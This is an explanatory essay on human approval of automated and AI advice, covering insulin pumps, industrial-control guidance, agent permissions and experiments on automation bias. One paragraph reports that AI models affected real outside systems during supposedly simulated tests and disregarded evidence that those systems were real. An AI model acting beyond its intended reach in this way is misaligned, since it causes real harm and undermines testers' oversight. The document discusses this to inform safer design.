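|---|---|---|
| Between meals and overnight | Predicts glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses insulin every five minutes | Nothing, unless an alarm sounds |
| Before a meal | Suggests a dose | Enters the carbohydrates, then confirms or changes the dose |
| Insulin at its maximum, or paused, for too long | Sounds an alarm and restricts automatic delivery | Tests their blood and checks the sensor and pump |
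| No sensor readings for 20 minutes | Uses the lower of two background rates and stops adjusting for glucose | Restores the connection or switches to manual mode |

The person handles meals because they know what they are about to eat, while the sensor detects a meal only once glucose starts to rise. A Cambridge University Hospitals leaflet for Control-IQ users says the system works well when glucose is stable but responds less well to the rapid changes that follow exercise or carbohydrates. The device makes the frequent small adjustments, which nobody could make every five minutes through the night.

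The alarm at maximum delivery addresses the invented example. If large amounts of insulin have not brought the reading down, the sensor may be wrong, so Insulet tells the user to check it against a blood test. Older versions of the pump made the user switch to manual mode for at least five minutes after this alarm. The new version lets the user return to full automatic delivery by tapping "OK". This is less disruptive, but a tap is weaker evidence that someone has done the blood test.

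### Passive and active AI in industrial control

Operators of power stations, water works and factories face the same choice with larger machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies advise them in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that control physical equipment.

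The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through their existing change management process, in which engineers review and approve changes to the plant. The agencies urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC use predictive maintenance as their main example of passive AI. In one fictional case, a company wants software to predict a generator's failure 30 days in advance, and the main risk is replacing equipment too early. Engineers would have weeks to inspect the generator before acting on the prediction. In another example, a maintenance system has read-only access to the plant's data, so it cannot send commands to the equipment. More generally, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends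 data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back into the control network.

For active AI, the agencies recommend three main safeguards:

- **Human approval.** Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where an AI updates the control logic, certain events should bring in a person, such as a reading that crosses a safety threshold or information from a different sensor.
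- **Fallback.** Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before they switch back.
- **No language models in safety decisions.** The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these sites, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

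A person can approve decisions about a reservoir that takes hours to fill, but an electrical relay acts too fast for human approval. When decisions are that fast, the fallback has to be automatic too, which is presumably why the agencies mention conventional automation alongside manual control. Manual control works as a fallback only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills.

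The advice on language models covers only decisions about physical safety, so a plant could still use one to summarise maintenance records. Language models have improved since the agencies wrote the advice, which weakens the argument that they are unreliable. But the agencies also warn that AI systems can be hard to audit and may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial control, and a more accurate model could still have both problems.

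### Permissions as actuators

For a software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer, the actuator may be permission to change files, make payments or run commands, rather than a valve or pump. A language model might write a command to delete a folder. In a chat window, the command is only text, but if another program runs whatever the model writes, the command deletes the folder. As with the bank's fraud model, whether the language model advises or acts depends on how it is set up.

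The IET article distinguishes drafting an email from sending it, and suggesting a change from applying it. It describes four steps of increasing authority: suggest, draft, route and execute. To route a change, the AI prepares it and sends it for approval without carrying it out. A person or an automatic workflow step may give the approval, so a company that says its agent "needs approval" should also say who or what approves.

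The article also points out that access determines the worst plausible outcome. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer questions about refunds, but gives it an account that can issue refunds of any size. One mistaken or manipulated refund could cost the shop a lot of money, even if the shop thinks of the agent as an adviser. Removing the permission to issue refunds is a stronger guarantee than telling the agent not to issue them, because it makes that loss impossible however badly the model behaves.

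An AI can also have permissions that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had affected real outside systems during tests because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated exercises to the internet. It also found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. Testers therefore have to check which systems a model can reach, because they can't rely on the "simulation" label or the model's judgement to prevent real effects.

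### When people always follow the advice

One objection to separating advice from action is that the distinction makes no practical difference if people follow all the advice. A person who confirms every suggested dose gets the same insulin as from an automatic pump, a few seconds later. An analyst who approves every block a model recommends adds a delay but no protection for honest customers, and the organisation can then blame the analyst for the model's mistakes.

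Some evidence suggests that users of insulin calculators come close to this. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) reports how often young users of the Omnipod 5 overrode its dose calculator. The median rate was between 2% and 4%, depending on age group, but some users overrode it much more often.

A low override rate does not show that people add nothing, however, because most of the advice may be right. Suppose two people each get 1,000 suggestions from a dose calculator, 20 of them dangerous, and each overrides 30. Someone who overrides at random will stop fewer than one dangerous dose on average, while someone who checks whenever a reading doesn't match how they feel might stop 15. Both have an override rate of 3%, so to tell them apart we need to know which suggestions were wrong, as researchers do in experiments on automated advice.

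One refusal can also prevent more than one mistake. A person who finds a faulty sensor will replace it, which prevents all the wrong doses that would have followed. The power to refuse is therefore valuable even if a person rarely uses it, as long as they use it when the advice is wrong. To do that, they need enough time to check and some information that the system lacks. Someone with neither can catch a wrong suggestion only by luck, so the objection is correct for them.

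## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Estimates vary widely. In a simulated intensive care unit, 92% of clinicians rejected an AI's unsafe advice, but students in a flight simulator followed 65% of an automated aid's wrong instructions. Part of the gap comes from differences in the people and tasks, and some of the rest comes from how researchers count mistakes.

### Measuring reliance on wrong advice

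The simplest measure is the rate of commission errors, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. If a bank's fraud model recommends blocking 50 honest customers and the analyst approves 40 of the blocks, the rate is 80%. Researchers measure omission errors by withholding the machine's alert during a real problem and counting how many people miss it. People also miss problems when they work without a machine, so this count means little without a comparison group that does the same task unaided.

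As with the insulin calculators, we learn little from how often people agree with the machine unless we know which advice was wrong. Suppose the fraud model and an analyst who never sees its scores are each right about 95 payments in 100. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 90 payments in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). A bank could therefore find 90% agreement even if its analysts never copied the model.

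An analyst who agrees with a wrong score might have made the same mistake without it, because some honest payments would look suspicious to anyone. Researchers can account for this by first asking for a judgment without the advice, then counting how often wrong advice turns a correct judgment into an incorrect one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates beside the images. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgments at a rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. Chance may account for some of the 7%, because an expert's estimates vary from one sitting to the next. The AI still improved the experts' results overall.

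With numbers, people can also move part of the way towards bad advice. Psychologists measure this with the "weight of advice":

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved half of the way towards the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. This is sensible if the AI is as accurate as the expert, but it carries nearly half of the AI's error into the final answer.

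Percentages from different experiments are also hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 civilians of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9% of the time. But many of those rounds had correct advice, which made this mistake impossible. When the advice was wrong, the chance of making it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, according to a statistical model.

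Kahn and colleagues also report that about 45% of responses in both groups showed "algorithm aversion", meaning that people rejected correct advice. This figure appears to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer already matched the advice, so it should not be read as the rate at which people refuse good advice.

### A flight simulator with an unreliable aid

In the 1990s, psychologists began to test whether automation makes people less watchful or they would miss things anyway. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events.

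In a basic flight simulator, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

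In Skitka's report to NASA, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed on average 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Excessive faith in the machine therefore does not fully explain why they followed it.

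The aid nevertheless improved their overall score, to 88.67 correct responses out of 100 from 83.68 without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop helping once it was wrong on about one event in five, although people would probably rely less on an aid that was wrong that often. The score also counts all mistakes equally, though some mistakes in a real cockpit are much worse than others.

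Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots did not do obviously better. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. So asking people how they check automated advice is a poor way to find out what they do.

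### When the evidence contradicts the AI

People who follow wrong advice may have had no way to question it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, therefore gave physicians evidence against an AI and tested whether they learned from it. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. A label, supposedly from an AI, described each patient as either highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug.

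The AI's labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome after every decision, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was 50 for both. Their average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others, so they were nearly right about the group they had treated less often.

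When physicians followed the labels, the results also seemed to confirm them. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. To notice the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates in the two groups among treated patients only.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in each group recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. The average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison. But that physician treated 11 of the other patients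 and left about 19 untreated, which should have raised some doubt about the drug.

Because the disease was fictitious, the physicians could not use their medical knowledge to catch the AI's mistakes. The experimenters also didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable given so much uncertainty. This defence seems stronger for the first few patients than for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training did not seem to protect the physicians in this task.

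*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods showed ten patient cases each to 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. For every case, participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. In some cases they also saw an AI's prediction, notes from the AI on relevant data, or both. When the prediction was wrong, they had contrary evidence in front of them.

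Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate predictions worsened it by more than 100%, even when the accompanying notes did not support them. These percentages measure changes in how well the ratings matched the patients' condition, not the share of participants who followed the AI. The same display can help or harm depending on the case, so an average over all cases could hide the harm. Rayo also reports that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

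### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure about a recommendation can decline to decide and ask for help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still use that option when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

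In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When people were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with it answered 9.2% correctly. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

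Three of the experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table compares the share of questions answered correctly by people with access to the AI and by paid participants without it.

| Experiment | With AI, unpaid | With AI, paid | Without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
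| AI on request, payment rule shown once | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| AI on request, payment rule shown with every question | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 27% |

Payment clearly helped. In the two experiments where people had to ask for the AI's answer, they also asked for it less often when money was at stake. But paid participants with an AI still did much worse than paid participants without one. In the second experiment in the table, those with the AI declined 8% of the questions and got 76% wrong, so under the payment rule they would lose an average of about 36 cents over six questions. Those without it declined 41% and would lose about 3 cents.

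The experimenters used small sums, and larger ones might have had more effect. They also did not record whether people checked the answers elsewhere. Still, participants lost money when they made mistakes, so it is hard to argue that they followed the AI only because they had nothing to lose.

Shaw and Nave (2026) call this kind of reliance "cognitive surrender", which *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) distinguishes from ordinary tool use. A student with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still decides what to calculate, whereas a person who surrenders adopts the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI was right, and people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect. The film experiments also measured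 how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not.

The extra confidence could be as harmful as the mistakes. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses Shaw and Nave's result to explain why a software team that accepts AI output uncritically may not realise how poorly it understands its own system. Similarly, an analyst who feels sure about a wrong block has no reason to call the customer.

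### Experts doing familiar work

People sometimes reject most of the bad advice they get. Festor et al. had physicians treat a mannequin in a simulated intensive care ward, where an AI recommended doses of two drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a treatment, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. They rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones.

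These physicians could tell good advice from bad much better than the students in the flight simulator. Eye-tracking glasses recorded 37% more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones. The physicians did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more often when the advice was unsafe, which suggests that they recognised a bad dose from experience and did not investigate why the AI had suggested it. Relying on experience would work for a dose far outside normal practice, but probably not for one that looks normal and is wrong for the patient.

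*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) supports the idea that familiar work makes a difference. It covers research on AI that explains its recommendations, and lists nine studies that found automation bias, one of them counted twice, and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker where experts did a task that matched their own work, and all four studies that found none tested experts in this way.

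Counting studies for and against is crude, since a small study may find no effect only because it is small. Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that many of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can see, so the effects of expertise and difficulty are hard to separate. But their explanation fits the other results reasonably well. The intensive care physicians accepted unsafe advice in 8% of cases, and the pathologists let wrong advice overturn a correct judgment at a rate of about 7%. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had the same kind of training but were working with an invented disease, and they did much worse.

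The West Point cadets were also less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice, and military training may be one reason. But Kahn and colleagues surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between.

This evidence supports asking for approval from people who know the work well enough to have made the decision themselves. It gives much less support to approval by someone who has never done the task or last did it years ago.

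### From reliance to everyday harm

Researchers have to supply plenty of wrong advice to see how people respond to it, so these rates don't measure how often people make mistakes with AI in ordinary use. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 events in 100, and the AI in the film experiments was wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly, though every model they tried failed on the hardest one.

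Everyday harm depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how often people follow its wrong advice. Suppose someone follows 80% of the wrong answers they receive. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 answers, they will make fewer than one mistake per 1,000 questions on average. If it is always wrong, they will make 800, even though their reliance on it is the same.

But the share of wrong recommendations that people follow may change as a system becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that concluded that people made more of these mistakes with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who have seen a system succeed 999 times may have stopped checking by the time it fails. A better AI would then produce fewer wrong recommendations, but people would follow a larger share of them. So we can't assume that the 65% from the flight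 simulator, or the 8% from the intensive care ward, applies to a system that is wrong 1% of the time.

### What approval adds

Most of these experiments compare people who have an AI with people who don't. To evaluate an approval step, it is more useful to compare an AI whose recommendations need a person's approval with the same AI acting alone.

The flight simulator data allow a rough version of this comparison. The aid would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly if it had carried out its own instructions, while students using it handled 88.67 correctly. The students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 mistakes but went wrong on about 5 of the 88 events where its instructions were correct, so human involvement added less than one correct response in 100. The students were also steering with a joystick, and some of those 5 errors may have been slow or missed responses rather than refusals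 to follow the aid. A person with no other task might have added more.

The same calculation works for any approval step. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the wrong ones stops 20 errors and approves the other 80. If the reviewer also rejects one in 500 of the 9,900 good recommendations, about 20 good ones are lost. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the approval step causes about as much harm as it prevents.

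More generally, approval does more good than harm if

p × d × H > (1 − p) × r × C

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer refuses, and H is the harm from a wrong recommendation that takes effect. On the other side, r is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer refuses, and C is the cost of each such refusal. The cost of the reviewer's time comes on top.

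A reviewer who catches far more errors can still refuse many correct recommendations. The next table applies the refusal rates from the simulated intensive care unit (d = 92% and r = 29%) to 10,000 recommendations from AIs of different quality.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors stopped | Good recommendations refused | Good ones refused per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,840 of 2,000 | 2,320 of 8,000 | 1.3 |
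| 1% | 92 of 100 | 2,871 of 9,900 | 31 |
| 0.1% | About 9 of 10 | 2,897 of 9,990 | 315 |

The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in every row, but the number of good recommendations refused for each error stopped rises steeply as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to find and just as many chances to refuse good advice. Real reviewers would probably refuse less often as they came to trust a better AI, which would lower this number but also let more errors through.

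Whether 31 refusals are too many depends on what happens after a refusal. A physician who rejects a safe dose prescribes another, which may be just as safe, so the refusal may not harm the patient, while an unsafe dose could kill. Requiring the physician's approval is then clearly worthwhile. If the bank's model recommends blocking 10,000 payments, of which 100 are honest, an analyst with the same refusal rates would let through 92 honest payments and 2,871 fraudulent ones. The bank would do better to let the model block payments without approval and make it easy for customers to reverse a mistake.

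Whether review is worthwhile can also depend on how much time it takes. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, so the reviewer who stops 20 errors works almost 17 hours for each error stopped.

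## What makes people check automated advice?

An analyst who approves 80% of a fraud model's wrong blocks may not be paying attention, or may have noticed that most of the model's recommendations are right and that checking them all would take the whole day. Experiments give some support to both explanations, and they need different remedies.

### Limited attention and the cost of checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency, which means monitoring an automatic system less than one should. They found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once, because the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners were complacent. On this view, people look where they expect something to happen, so they shift their attention from a reliable machine to their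 other work.

The second explanation treats a check as something a person pays for. It is worth the price if

p × d × H > V

where p, d and H are, as before, the chance of an error, the chance of catching it and the harm it would do, and V is the cost of the check. Suppose a model is wrong 0.1% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and an error costs $1,000. The check is then worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000, or 50 cents. If an error costs $100,000, the same check is worth $50.

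A two-minute check by an analyst who earns $30 an hour costs the bank $1. The table compares that check with a 20-second glance that catches only 20% of errors.

| Type of check | Cost | Value if an error costs $1,000 | Value if an error costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-second glance | 17 cents | 20 cents | $20 |
| Two-minute check | $1 | 50 cents | $50 |

With the smaller loss, a quick look is just worth the effort and a thorough check is not, so a sensible analyst skims. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal model of this kind, in which a worker can find obvious errors with little effort but has to redo the calculation or consult an expert to find the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to programmers who skim an AI agent's changes to their code. When the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review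 becomes rational even for someone who means to be careful.

The bank and the analyst may also get different answers from the formula. If the analyst faces no penalty for a wrong block but is reprimanded for a slow queue, the analyst gains nothing by checking, however much the bank loses. A longer queue also raises V, as in the queue models.

Both explanations predict that people will check less as a machine becomes more reliable, so that finding doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ on workload and stakes. If attention is the limit, removing the analyst's other tasks should increase checking a lot, and a bonus should increase it less. If people are saving effort, making checks easier or raising the stakes should lead to more checking even when reviewing the advice is their only task.

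The students who followed the unreliable aid in the flight simulator were also steering with a joystick, which fits the attention account. But Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found heavy reliance on wrong advice among people who had only one task. They had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They followed wrong suggestions more often when the maze was harder to solve, and less often when a correct answer earned more money. So at least some of what looks like inattention depends on how much effort checking takes and how much people gain from being right.

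### Time pressure

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the 28 experts judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. A judgment counted as correct if it put the share of tumour cells on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one DNA test. Wrong estimates from the AI led experts to abandon a correct judgment in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% in both conditions.

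However, the mistakes were larger under time pressure. The final estimates in those cases missed the true share of tumour cells by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With 19 cases on each side, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under pressure is stronger, because it uses all 560 estimates. The weight of the AI's figure in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

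The AI corrected 29 wrong judgments about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for the test, but overturned 38 correct ones. On that question, these switches did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

Taking the AI away from hurried experts would still have increased their average error. The countdown raised that error from 13.6 points to 15.3 without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Experts in a hurry with the AI therefore did better on average than experts with plenty of time and no AI.

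Researchers disagree about whether time pressure generally makes people rely more on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that it does. Rosbach and colleagues consider the findings mixed, since another experiment found less reliance when time was critical. Their own experiment used a countdown, but they point out that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting. Its results are therefore better evidence about short deadlines than about long queues.

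### The effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks and safeguards, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, which the workers marked as correct or incorrect. Half the workers also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

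The extra typing made those workers reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also accepted more correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others.

The extra work in this experiment is separate from V, since a worker does it only after finding an error. Workers who know this have a reason not to find one. Many approval screens have the same flaw, because accepting takes one click while refusing requires a written reason. A bank could ask for a reason in both cases, which takes longer, or in neither, which loses a useful record.

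Reviewers miss some errors because they lack knowledge, not because checking takes effort. Workers caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% when seeing the problem required understanding the definitions of the emissions categories. For errors like these, d is low and an easier screen would change little.

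Checking also becomes harder as the AI produces more to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes a document that is equally likely to be clean or to contain two false claims. A reader checks a random sample of the claims and finds nothing wrong. To be at least 80% sure that the document is clean, the reader has to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. After five checks, the reader can be 82% sure that the 10-claim document is clean but only 53% sure of the 80-claim one, up from 50% before checking.

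### Training, source and stated confidence

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the civilians did. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians. But neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. Something about the cadets made a difference, but the experiment can't show whether it was a course they took, their motivation or how the academy selects them.

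Neither group treated recommendations from an AI very differently from those from a human analyst. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague, and replacing the AI with a human adviser would not remove it.

Participants were also told either that their adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while civilians changed theirs about equally often for both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust among the cadets. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on the description didn't help the cadets. Trusting a better-tested system more would help only where that system is more accurate.

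### Rejecting good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good automated advice. Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing than the civilians to take good advice.

Rejecting correct automated advice can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under extreme stress. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans overall.

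Aversion makes many remedies look better than they are. If most of the advice in an experiment is wrong, anything that makes people more suspicious will improve their scores. The emissions experiment had this problem, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Beck and colleagues found that a person's attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and that sceptics were more accurate. This doesn't show that sceptics make better reviewers in general, because they also rejected more of the figures that were right. With an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, they might do worse than people who trust it.

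### Judging first

One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. Psychologists call designs that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing". Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such designs, including a delay before the AI's explanation appeared, reduced reliance on wrong advice but also on correct advice, which cancelled much of the benefit. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that chooses designs based on staff feedback may remove the most effective ones.

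Making a judgment before seeing the advice takes as long as doing the task without help. For simple recognition, that may be only seconds. The cadets identified each aircraft this way within ten seconds. For the bank, it could take too long. With 24 payments an hour, adding 20 seconds to every two-minute review would raise the analyst's average time per payment, including the wait, from ten minutes to 35. Adding 30 seconds would leave the analyst no spare capacity, and the queue would never stabilize.

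In a milder version, people consider the case for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 75% of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

In a second experiment, participants could check the model's answers online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who don't know a subject may find support for almost any plausible answer, so more time to check can increase their confidence without improving their accuracy.

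### Explanations

Two papers suggest that an AI's explanations may not help people check its advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how much people relied on the AI but not how accurate they were. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably.

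Vasconcelos and colleagues argue persuasively that these failures occur because reading the explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task. Some of their participants solved mazes with the AI's suggested route drawn on them, so a wrong suggestion showed up as a line crossing a wall. On small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, the line made no difference. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced reliance on wrong suggestions and improved accuracy. The benefit was larger when an explanation was easier to check, and a drawn line takes less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right".

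Mistakes in these explanations were unusually easy to see, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall. A fraud model's reasons for blocking a card may not expose its mistakes as clearly. The bank can make them easier to spot by showing evidence instead of arguments, such as the customer's note about travelling abroad next to the score. This could also save time. If it cut a review from two minutes to 90 seconds, the analyst would settle each payment in under four minutes on average, including its wait in the queue, instead of ten. Making checks quicker is therefore one of the few remedies that become more useful as the queue grows.

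Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which warned people about the AI's possible ethnic bias. The 48 participants, all non-experts, decided whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. With the warnings, their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they worked alone, but only marginally less than with balanced AI recommendations and no warnings. The experimenters generated the bias levels at random, so the result is better evidence of how people respond to a warning than of how well anyone can measure an AI's bias.

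### Displayed confidence and general warnings

If an AI can tell which of its answers are doubtful, a reviewer can read its confidence score in a second and may save hours of checking. Suppose the bank's model makes ten errors in 10,000 payments, and five of them are among the 100 payments it is least sure about. At $1,000 lost per error, a two-minute check prevents an average loss of $25 on each of those 100 payments and about 25 cents on each of the rest. Checking only the 100 costs the bank $100 in wages and prevents about $2,500 in losses.

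This works very well when the problem is volume, but it misses the five errors the model made with high confidence. It also depends on accurate confidence figures, so the bank has to test them against known outcomes.

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is even easier to give, but its effect probably wears off. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people start from the error rate they hear and revise it with every outcome they see. Suppose an analyst hears that the fraud model is wrong 10% of the time and gives that figure as much weight as 20 past cases. After 180 correct recommendations in a row, simple averaging brings the analyst's estimate down to 1%. That estimate may be accurate, but if the model's errors come in clusters, for example when fraudsters change their methods, the analyst will be least watchful when the next cluster begins.

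### Accountability and pay

Reviewers personally have more to lose from a missed error when they are held accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

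Paying for accuracy has had less consistent effects. Higher pay for correct answers reduced reliance on wrong advice in the mazes, and payment also helped somewhat in the experiments with questions about films. In the emissions experiment, a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that workers may already have been doing their best.

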